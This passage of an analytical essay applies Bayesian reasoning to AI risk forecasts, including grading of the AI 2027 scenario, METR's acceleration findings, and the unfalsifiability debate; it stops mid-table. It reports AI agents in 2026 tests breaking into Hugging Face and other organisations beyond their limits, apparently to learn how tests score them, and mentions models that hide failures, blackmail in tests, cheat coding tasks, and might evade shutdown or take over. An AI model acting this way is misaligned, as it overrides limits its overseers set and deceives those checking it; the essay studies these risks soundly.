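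Christiano had also said in advance that, after a gold medal, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Those changes imply likelihood ratios of about 2 and 2.3. Because he had published these estimates, he couldn't easily decide afterwards that the olympiad had never mattered.

But he thought the result would be weak evidence about their deeper disagreements, such as whether progress is smooth in fields that receive heavy investment, because few people had been investing in automated theorem proving. The two men had looked for a better test but couldn't find one that they clearly disagreed about and that would be settled in time.

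### The argument from failed predictions of doom

Some people reject warnings about AI because doomsayers in general have a poor record. They argue that people once feared trains, electricity and the millennium bug, and the world survived, so it will survive AI too.

A few examples of false alarms prove little, because someone who looks for them will find them whether they are common or rare. The same is true of examples of mistaken skepticism. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of using atoms as a source of power, and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that a great expert can wrongly call something impossible, but it does not show that extremely powerful AI is possible.

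The strongest version of the argument is that people invent and spread frightening stories about new technology whether or not the danger is real. Many of these stories sounded plausible at the time, but few came true. A plausible story is therefore weak evidence of danger, and a listener who can't judge the details should start by assigning the danger a low probability.

The record of similar warnings is a reasonable starting point, but the listener still has to consider the evidence for this one. Suppose one such warning in a hundred is correct. If the specific evidence is 20 times as probable when the danger is real as when it isn't, the listener's credence should rise from 1% to about 17%. A mechanism that researchers have measured might justify a ratio of 20, but a vivid story can't, because false warnings come with vivid stories too.

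The starting figure depends on which past warnings she counts.

| Comparison class | Example | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Popular fears about new technology | Victorian fears that train travel drove passengers mad | Many false alarms |
| Fears that the relevant experts rejected | A 2008 lawsuit over black holes from the Large Hadron Collider | The experts were right |
| Dangers that people worked to remove | The millennium bug and damage to the ozone layer | Less harm, at least partly because people acted |
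| Warnings of serious harm with scientific support | Tobacco and lead in petrol | Correct, and people acted late |
| Warnings of human extinction | Nanotechnology by 2010 | All those that have come due failed, as they must have for anyone to count them |

The collider is a poor match for AI because physicists broadly agreed that it was safe, while prominent AI researchers disagree about whether AI is. Tobacco and lead seem closer in that respect, but doctors could count patients who were already ill, and nobody can yet count victims of extremely powerful AI. Tobacco and lead are also on the list because their dangers turned out to be real. To estimate how often such warnings are right, someone would have to collect warnings without regard to whether they came true, much as Luu used an existing list of futurists.

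A narrower class is more relevant but contains fewer cases. If a fifth of the warnings in some class were correct, three in a row would all fail about half the time. The listener should therefore try several reasonable classes, and if the resulting estimates differ widely, she should give her starting credence less weight and rely more on the specific evidence.

The failures of past doomsayers should otherwise count in the same way as one forecaster's failures. They matter to someone who believes in AI risk mainly because worried people sound convincing, but much less to someone who has examined the argument, unless that argument repeats a step that failed before. The Victorian fear of trains, for example, did not rest on anything like the AI risk argument's claims about power, goals and oversight.

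### What false alarms do to trust

False alarms can do harm even when they prove nothing about the next danger. Suppose three-quarters of a county's tornado sirens are false alarms. Residents may become slower to take shelter, so more of them could die when a tornado comes.

The next siren is probably false too, so those residents may have judged the sirens correctly. But if one siren in four is real, taking shelter may still be worth the trouble, and the false alarms have not made tornadoes less common.

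Forecasters may be able to limit the loss of trust without giving fewer warnings. If officials tell residents beforehand that only one siren in four will be followed by a tornado, three false alarms in a row give them little reason to feel misled. If the sirens are independent, any three in a row have a 42% chance of all being false alarms.

A weather forecaster's audience sees the outcome within hours and soon learns what a 30% chance means. Someone who warns of an AI catastrophe may never get that feedback. If she also gives no probability, listeners will probably count every year without a catastrophe against her.

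## AI forecasts that have already come due

Most of the published AI forecasts that have come due were about how quickly AI would improve or how people would use it. Fewer were about the goals of AI systems, the part of the danger people disagree about most. The results are therefore a much better test of threat models' claims about AI progress and use than of their claims about AI systems' goals.

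### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, the AI exterminates humanity.

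When the scenario appeared, its dates were earlier than its authors' median forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They therefore expected events to unfold somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and such a delay should count against them less than against a reader who was sure of 2027.

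In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. The table gives some of the predictions behind that figure, and one about OpenBrain's rivals that the group judged separately.

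| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The bug-fixing score rose by only a fifth of the amount forecast in the scenario. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also overestimated it, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81%. Because both forecasts were too high, the scenario's miss is weak evidence that the respondents had a more accurate picture of AI.

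Most of the descriptive predictions came true. As predicted, AI personal assistants struggled to find users and specialised coding agents spread quickly. The group gave itself little credit for correctly predicting that companies would train their models to follow a written specification of good behaviour, because this was already true when the scenario appeared.

### How the 65% depends on the averaging

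Seven of the fifteen graded predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. The group preferred to combine the predictions within each category before averaging the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. It didn't want the forecasts of computing power to dominate, because it thought the main uncertainty about AI's future is what a given amount of computing power will achieve.

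The next table stretches the scenario's dates by each figure, starting from April 2025.

| Way of averaging | Pace | Programming fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario itself | 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| By prediction, median | 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| By prediction, mean | 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| The group's overall figure | 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
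| By category, lowest figure | 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |

The choice of average shifts the forecast date for superintelligence by 17 months. The group also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, so it forecast that the whole transition would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Averaging by category seems better here, because seven forecasts of computing power tend to succeed or fail together and so aren't seven independent tests. But a forecaster who chooses the categories after seeing the results can influence her own grade, so she should publish them with the forecast. The AI Futures Project reported both averages and released its spreadsheet, which at least lets readers try other categories.

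A drawing error had a similar effect on one of the most important predictions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. At 80% reliability, the horizon for coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model that matched the scenario. But their published graph mistakenly showed a steeper curve, and the horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve.

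Both figures are correct. The 1.04 figure tests the model's reasoning, so it is the one to use when judging whether the model deserves trust. The other tests what the public was told, and a government that had planned from the graph would have expected progress that didn't come. The early match doesn't guarantee that progress will follow the rest of the curve, which requires a horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026.

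The grading tested the scenario's pace, an auxiliary assumption that the power claim does not depend on. The miss may even have supported that claim. Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster gave 20% to the scenario's pace, 30% to a somewhat slower pace, and 50% to a much slower one. If a result near 65% had a 15% chance on the first view, 60% on the second and 10% on the third, her probabilities become 12%, 69% and 19%. The view that progress would be much slower has lost more support than the scenario's own pace.

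### The August 2026 regrading

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, again depending on the measures and the average. The increase doesn't by itself show that AI progress had sped up, because they had also changed which predictions they counted. They dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, which included the poor result on bug-fixing, and those about late-2025 computing power, which had gone well. Grading the same predictions both times would have given a cleaner comparison.

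The AI Futures Project said its biggest error was its prediction about public attention to AI. The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase, although the authors thought AI had plainly become more prominent and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. They may well be right, and a better measure would help next time, but the prediction still failed.

The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of that. They judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than the scenario's OpenBrain, because neither company was yet secure against current AI agents. The security error matters more to the threat model than the other misses. The scenario overestimated how well a company would protect itself, which slightly supports the oversight claim.

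### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast of catastrophe, but within months he had moved his dates earlier. The table shows the two forecasters' medians, but its rows use three different milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose. A superhuman AI researcher is one that the company would keep over its whole research staff.

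| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

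The April 2026 figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A forecaster who can foresee that her next revision will be later should make it now, so honest revisions should be hard to predict. It is therefore reasonable for revisions to go in both directions, and more suspect if they always go the same way, though large swings suggest that she was too confident before each one.

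In August, the authors clarified that these dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which they had not previously made clear. The forecasts are void if governments or companies deliberately slow AI down.

In the simplest of the August methods, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, and that the extra speed, above the normal rate of 1, doubled every five months. He thought an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, so the extra speed had to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. His own median was six months earlier because he relied mainly on a fuller model.

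The group ran the fuller model in three versions, based on programmers' speed, time horizons and company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. This agreement was weak evidence because the versions shared most of their structure and the same three people had estimated the inputs. Agreement among three separate teams would have been stronger evidence.

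### An acceleration that the model had thought unlikely

In November 2026 the model failed in the opposite direction. METR had spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that share.

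In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, an acceleration that came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even the fastest-progress version of their model had put the probability of such an acceleration below 4%. All of the authors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

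If a model gave an event a 4% chance and a rival gave it 40%, observing the event is strong evidence against the first model, with a likelihood ratio of 10. But nobody observed the acceleration directly. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of publishing the report it did if the acceleration was real, and a 20% chance if it was not. The probability of the report is then 22% on the old model (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) and 44% on the faster rival (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), which lowers the likelihood ratio to about 2.

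Forecasters have good reasons to allow for error in the estimate. METR acknowledged that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. However, METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a narrower range for the benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast since October 2025.

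Lifland and colleagues also revised their dates by keeping only the simulated futures in which the acceleration matched METR's estimate. Those futures gave a median of February 2027 for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher. Bayes' rule allows this in principle, but here the result depends on rare runs of a model that had just failed, and the team could not say with confidence why it had failed. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, a more defensible range for someone who no longer trusts the model.

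In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought people who changed their minds so sharply over one report should have updated months before, because the companies had already been describing the same trend.

### Test scores and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that these forecasts all rest on the wrong measurements. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own researchers' use of AI. At 80% reliability, AI systems completed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated by more than a hundredfold the length of real tasks that AI could complete.

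Part of the gap can be explained without faulting the forecast. METR times generally skilled people, while an expert working on familiar software may be up to ten times as fast. The scenario also included a warning that real work might differ from tests. If the gap stayed at a hundredfold, it would be about seven doublings, and at one doubling every four months the scenario would be a little over two years late.

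Naam argues that the gap is growing. If he is right, pushing the forecast back by a fixed amount won't correct it, because better test scores are not turning into longer real tasks at the expected rate. The assumption that they would is peripheral to the power claim but nearly central to *AI 2027*, whose route to superintelligence depends on AI speeding up AI research. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that greater spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

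The *AI 2027* scenario looks better when compared with other people's forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress. A forecaster choosing between *AI 2027* and the typical expectation in 2025 should therefore move towards the scenario on test performance, but be much less sure about real research, where the companies' figures cover less than a year.

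### Whether the pace tells us anything about misalignment

None of these measurements tests the goals claim. In *AI 2027*'s account of 2025, OpenBrain's researchers find that their model flatters them and, in a few contrived demonstrations, hides evidence of its failures. They cannot tell whether it is deeply committed to honesty or has only learned to appear honest when someone can check. A safe system and a dangerous one could both fit that description, so the description's accuracy is little evidence for either, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

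The scenario made one checkable prediction about AI conduct. It predicted that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project treated this as a possible counterexample but did not decide whether it counted, because the prediction excluded behaviour that users had encouraged, and users had partly encouraged this. Even a clear miss would have been stronger evidence about xAI's quality control than about the goals of future systems.

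In November, Lifland and colleagues called for a pause partly because they thought companies were not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. The new evidence in their post was about speed. In the running example, raising the power claim from 50% to 70% and leaving the other two unchanged raises the probability of the whole threat model from 20% to 28%. The new dates strengthen the case for acting soon, because they leave less time to find out whether the goals claim is true.

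### AI-assisted biological attack

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that extrapolating from existing systems suggested a substantial risk that, within two to three years, AI could supply the knowledge many people lacked to carry out large-scale biological attacks. The three years ended in July 2026.

He was describing an ability that AI might acquire without proper safeguards, not predicting an attack, so the absence of a large AI-assisted attack is weak evidence against his claim. He also gave no probability. "Substantial risk" could mean 10% or 60%, so no one can calculate exactly how much any outcome should count.

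In 2025 OpenAI raised its rating of its models' biological capability to High, and Anthropic adopted its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The AI Futures Project took both steps as signs that its biological predictions were on track. These steps are only moderate evidence, because both companies described them as precautions and neither claimed to have shown that its model had crossed the threshold.

A randomised trial by the research group Active Site, published in 2026, tested more directly whether AI helps novices complete laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. Some of the 153 participants could use AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. Four of those with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%).

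With so few successes, the trial can rule out a large effect better than a small one. Suppose the true success rate without AI was 6%. Four successes among the 77 people with AI would be about eight times as probable if AI made no difference as if it doubled the rate, but only about twice as probable if AI made no difference as if it raised the rate by half. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of about 11%.

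A central claim in threat models of biological misuse is that AI substantially helps people who would otherwise fail. The trial is evidence against this claim for novices using mid-2025 models, which came out about two years after Amodei spoke. It is much weaker evidence about trained scientists or about models released a year later. A forecaster should lower her credence that the danger had arrived by 2025 much more than her credence that it will eventually arrive.

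### AI propaganda

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has a longer record. He published it in August 2021, before ChatGPT, and it described each year up to 2026. It correctly predicted models that reason step by step, training runs costing over $100 million, and American restrictions on exports of AI chips. It also predicted that governments and political movements would use AI for propaganda and censorship so heavily that public debate would deteriorate, but such use did not grow to that scale by the predicted dates.

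The prediction assumed that AI would be persuasive, that political groups would deploy it widely, and that many people would see it and pay attention to it. The first assumption held up fairly well. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth. The other assumptions look weaker. After the 2024 elections, Meta said that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated.

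Meta's figure can include only AI content that someone recognised, so it might omit propaganda that passed as human writing. But anyone who defends the forecast by citing undetected propaganda needs another way to find it, such as leaked plans or accounts that investigators trace to one operator.

Widespread use is central to a threat model in which the harm is the collapse of public debate, so the failed prediction should considerably lower a forecaster's credence in that model for the 2020s. Widespread use is less important in the running example, where better propaganda might make it harder for a government to organise good oversight, but the oversight could fail for many other reasons.

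Kokotajlo's errors in his two scenarios, on propaganda, public attention and the merger of Chinese AI projects, concern how people would respond to AI. He did better on what AI would be able to do. The export restrictions are an exception, and there are too few cases to establish a pattern. Still, readers have some reason to trust the technical steps in his next scenario more than the political ones.

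### Language models and human values

A dispute from 2023 bears more directly on the goals claim. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had long stressed that human values would be hard to specify, because any short description leaves out something important. Yet GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, could judge everyday moral situations about as sensibly as most people. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had shown this part of the problem to be easier than MIRI had expected.

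He did not claim that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand human values, or that developers now knew how to make an AI system act on them. Yudkowsky and others associated with MIRI replied that they had always assumed a very capable system would understand what people value, and had feared that it would pursue something else.

The original texts give each side some support. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. When a man asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, it blows the building up, which does get her out. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality. A reader could fairly infer that writing such a wish was one of the main obstacles. If so, GPT-4 is evidence that the obstacle is smaller than it looked.

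But MIRI's defence predates GPT-4. Rob Bensinger, who works there, published the essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* in 2013. *The Value Learning Problem*, a mid-2010s MIRI paper by Nate Soares, warned that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. By the tests for justified revisions, this distinction is not an after-the-fact excuse, because Bensinger published it ten years before the contrary evidence appeared.

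The deletion test similarly suggests that the claim that values are hard to specify is peripheral. The threat survives without it, because an AI system might still acquire other goals in training even if values are easy to specify. The threat may be smaller, though, because developers can use one model's moral judgement to train another. How much that helps depends on whether the second model learns the values or only learns to produce outputs that the first rates highly.

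Suppose a forecaster's 50% for the goals claim included ten percentage points that came from the difficulty of specifying values, and she dropped half of those points because of GPT-4. Her credence in the goals claim would fall to 45%, and in the whole threat model from 20% to 18%. The two sides can reasonably disagree about those ten points. MIRI had not forecast, with a date and a probability, what a language model would be able to judge, so its forecasts can't be used to determine the size of the update.

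### Unauthorised actions by AI agents

In 2026 AI agents took actions outside their tests that their developers had not authorised. The best-documented case is a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's inquiry into the agents' behaviour, published on 26 August and listed in its *Featured Research*, found that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly.

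Several threat models had predicted such conduct, though without dates. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and resist interference. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei co-wrote, described systems that exploit flaws in how people score them. *AI 2027* predicted that training models to write code on their own would also make them good hackers.

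These accounts differ about what the agents were pursuing. The agents might have had hidden long-term goals, they might have pursued the assigned task and ignored the limits on it, or a badly designed test might have misled them into breaking limits they would otherwise have respected. METR concluded from its inquiry that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them, which fits the second account best.

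The table shows how a forecaster might update on the incidents and then on the apparent motive. She thinks such incidents had a 60% chance of happening in 2026 under each of the first two accounts and a 15% chance under the third. Given the incidents, she puts the chance of that apparent motive at 20% under the first account, 60% under the second and 30% under the third.

| Explanation | Before | After the incidents | After the finding about motive |
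|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden long-term goals | 20% | 29% | 13% |
| Pursuit of the task without regard for limits | 40% | 57% | 77% |
| Respect for limits, but a misleading test | 40% | 14% | 10% |

Her credence in hidden long-term goals ends lower than it began. An advocate of that account could object that the 20% is too low because a system with such goals might disguise its reasons. If the figure were 60% instead, the finding about motive would barely distinguish between the first two accounts, and her credence in hidden goals would stay close to 30%.

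The claim about goals can be true without secret plans, because a system that pursues its task without regard for limits could also endanger people. The combined probability of the first two explanations rises from 60% to 90%. This is a large update about the agents of 2026 but a smaller one about extremely powerful systems, because developers may train the behaviour out before such systems exist.

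The incidents also bear on the oversight claim. People did detect and contain the agents, which a sceptic can count in favour of oversight. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and according to OpenAI's technical report from August, OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until four days later, a week after the attack ended. A more capable system could do far more harm in a week.

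## AI risk predictions that are still untested

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were far weaker than the systems most threat models are about. No one has yet tested whether a much more capable system would pursue dangerous goals, or whether anyone could stop it. Some predictions about such systems have deadlines years away, and others have no deadline because nobody knows how to measure what they describe.

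### What each threat model expects first

The last claim in the table belongs to critics of the threat models, who also rely on predictions that nobody can check yet.

| Claim | Why it is untested | What its supporters expect to see first |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research leads to a rapid takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within months | People still direct AI research | AI systems that run whole research projects, then sudden jumps in efficiency |
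| Dangerous goals persist in far more capable systems | Such systems don't exist, and nobody can reliably read a system's goals | Systems that behave well when people check and worse when they don't |
| AI systems can survive outside human control | One version comes due at the end of 2030 | Systems that can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown |
| AI could kill nearly everyone, even if people resisted | Nobody can test it safely | Deadlier technologies, or smaller disasters with rising death tolls |
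| Developers get only one try at making such a system safe | No system has crossed the threshold | Very little, since safety methods should seem to work until then |
| Developers can keep fixing dangerous behaviour as it appears | No system has crossed the threshold | More capable systems that are at least as easy to control |

*AI 2027* gives an unusually detailed sequence of events for the second claim. In a summary by S.K., a commenter on the forum LessWrong, OpenBrain's early models stay well behaved because they learn mostly from tasks with checkable answers. A later model, Agent-3, picks up bad goals while learning to do research on its own. Nobody notices, because it no longer reasons in text that people can read. Its successor, Agent-4, works against its makers.

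The AI Futures Project concedes that the first systems to automate AI research may still reason mostly in honest English, which would make bad goals much easier to find and its story more hopeful. A forecaster can check for such reasoning well before any catastrophe.

The "one try" claim is much harder to check because it implies that developers will get reassuring results from weaker systems whether or not their methods would work on stronger ones.

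### Why an untested prediction changes nothing

Until a prediction comes due, a forecaster has no outcome to update on using Bayes' rule. Neither advocates nor critics can count the lack of a result as evidence for their side. The forecaster keeps whatever credence her other evidence justifies, which need not be near 50%.

Waiting can still be informative if the event could have happened already, as the hope function showed. When a risk is hard to measure, the value of finding nothing depends on how good the test was. Suppose a forecaster is 50% sure that a system has dangerous goals, and a test that never gives false alarms finds none. If the test would have caught such goals 95% of the time, her credence falls to about 5%. If it would have caught them only 30% of the time, her credence falls to about 41%. If nobody has a working test, it stays at 50%.

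### The charge of unfalsifiability

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the threat model in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, will remain untested for as long as anyone is alive. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the dispute, but their argument has to be judged separately from that stake.

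The book predicts that companies training AI with anything like present methods will get systems whose preferences are alien to ours, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want.

Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory about how training shapes AI systems make testable predictions about existing systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might also be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

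Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour by AI as evidence for their theory. In their online appendix, they list six kinds, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, and say these look just like what the theory predicts. The critics reply that such behaviour is rare, and that it is human, since Hitler was a person. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that AI with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares, they say, claimed only afterwards that their theory had always allowed for this.

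The charge that a theory makes no distinctive near-term predictions is most damaging when its supporters are nearly certain. An astronomer who is sure that an asteroid will hit the earth can say where to point a telescope next month. A scientist who projects the climate of 2100 also has figures for 2040 and 2070. If someone understands AI well enough to be 99% sure of the eventual outcome, it is strange that they have no distinctive forecast about anything earlier.

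The critics who call the theory unfalsifiable also say that people rarely catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which they consider the theory's most natural prediction. Both complaints can be fair only if they apply to different versions of the theory. One version predicts that weak systems should already be plotting, so it is falsifiable and, by the critics' account, doing badly. The other predicts that systems will plot only when they could win, which fits everything seen so far. Forecasters should ask advocates which version they hold before the next test, and keep them to it.

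### How much the replies can support

S.K. defends the second version by arguing that no existing AI system could take over or survive without people, so plotting to kill them would gain it nothing. If that is right, the absence of plots was likely whether or not the theory is true, and is only weak evidence against it. But anyone who uses this defence must also say roughly how capable a system has to be before we should expect attempts. Otherwise they can always say that the latest system was slightly too weak.

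S.K. also disputes that the misbehaviour was human, citing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it. S.K. adds that human drives wouldn't make AI systems safe, since people with those drives have committed genocide. This second point is stronger because the goals claim requires only that the goals endanger people, whether or not they are alien. The critics have therefore weakened Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of the danger more than they have weakened the goals claim itself.

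Yudkowsky argues that an end point can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. A beginner playing a strong chess program can predict that she will lose, but not which moves the program will make. Similarly, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can predict exactly when.

Measurements support the predictions in both examples. Chess programs have beaten strong players in many games, and physicists have timed the decay of vast numbers of atoms. There is no such record for extremely powerful AI. The chess example also assumes that AI systems and humanity are two players in a game that only one can win, which is one of the claims the critics deny.

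The history of flight is a closer comparison. People could see from birds that flight was physically possible long before anyone could build an aeroplane, but they couldn't tell from birds when the first one would be built or how many early pilots would crash. Similarly, this reply can support taking the power claim seriously and treating catastrophe as a real possibility, but not 99% confidence in catastrophe.

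Other defenders say the charge of unfalsifiability applies equally to the critics. Suppose two people expect AI systems to become steadily more capable and, as developers fix each fault, more obedient. One thinks the fixes will stop working once a system can resist them, and the other thinks they will keep working. Both theories predict the same observations before that point, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and if the first theory is unfalsifiable until then, the second is too.

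Barnett and colleagues hold something like the second theory. They argue that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and corrected them. They expect a long middle period in which AI systems, like Microsoft today, are hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, which would give developers time to learn. This is a good argument against a sudden threshold, but their evidence comes entirely from systems that could not have resisted correction.

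If forecasters can't test a claim, they can't test its denial either, so the lack of a test doesn't show which side is wrong. Each side keeps the credence it had before, and anyone at 99% or 0.1% has to justify that figure on other grounds.

The two sides are also tied only if they made the same forecasts. Suppose the optimists had given a 90% chance that chatbots as capable as today's would be mostly friendly, and the pessimists 60%. After seeing mostly friendly chatbots, someone who started at even odds should give the pessimists a 40% chance of being right. The pessimists forecast better than people who doubted that AI would become this capable in their lifetimes, but that supports the claim about AI's power.

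### Looking for a near-term disagreement

If the two sides expect the same things for years, they can't learn much from waiting. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out how far this was true by bringing together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it for an eight-week project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which was a follow-up to the institute's tournament. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

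The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, while the median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. "Catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse so severe that the world's population or economy stayed tiny for at least a million years. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the increased attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4, a development outside the project.

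Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The groups also largely agreed about how powerful AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, how well society would respond, and how long all this would take. The median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among sceptics.

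A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who predicts more of the same. Another replied that this was probably true but long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and saw the sceptics' refusal to change their views as a strong sign that the arguments for concern are too weak. Both points have merit, but superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the earlier tournament, so their refusal is weaker evidence here than it would be on a subject they had forecast well.

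Participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. Many popular indicators, such as whether American economic growth would average 4% a year or whether the government would require tests before companies release AI systems, made no difference to the median estimate in either group. The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

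One of the best questions for reducing the disagreement was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by 31 December 2030 that leading AI models can, in the wild, plan effectively how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The table gives the answers of the pair of participants with the median result on this question, under the study's pseudonyms.

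| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
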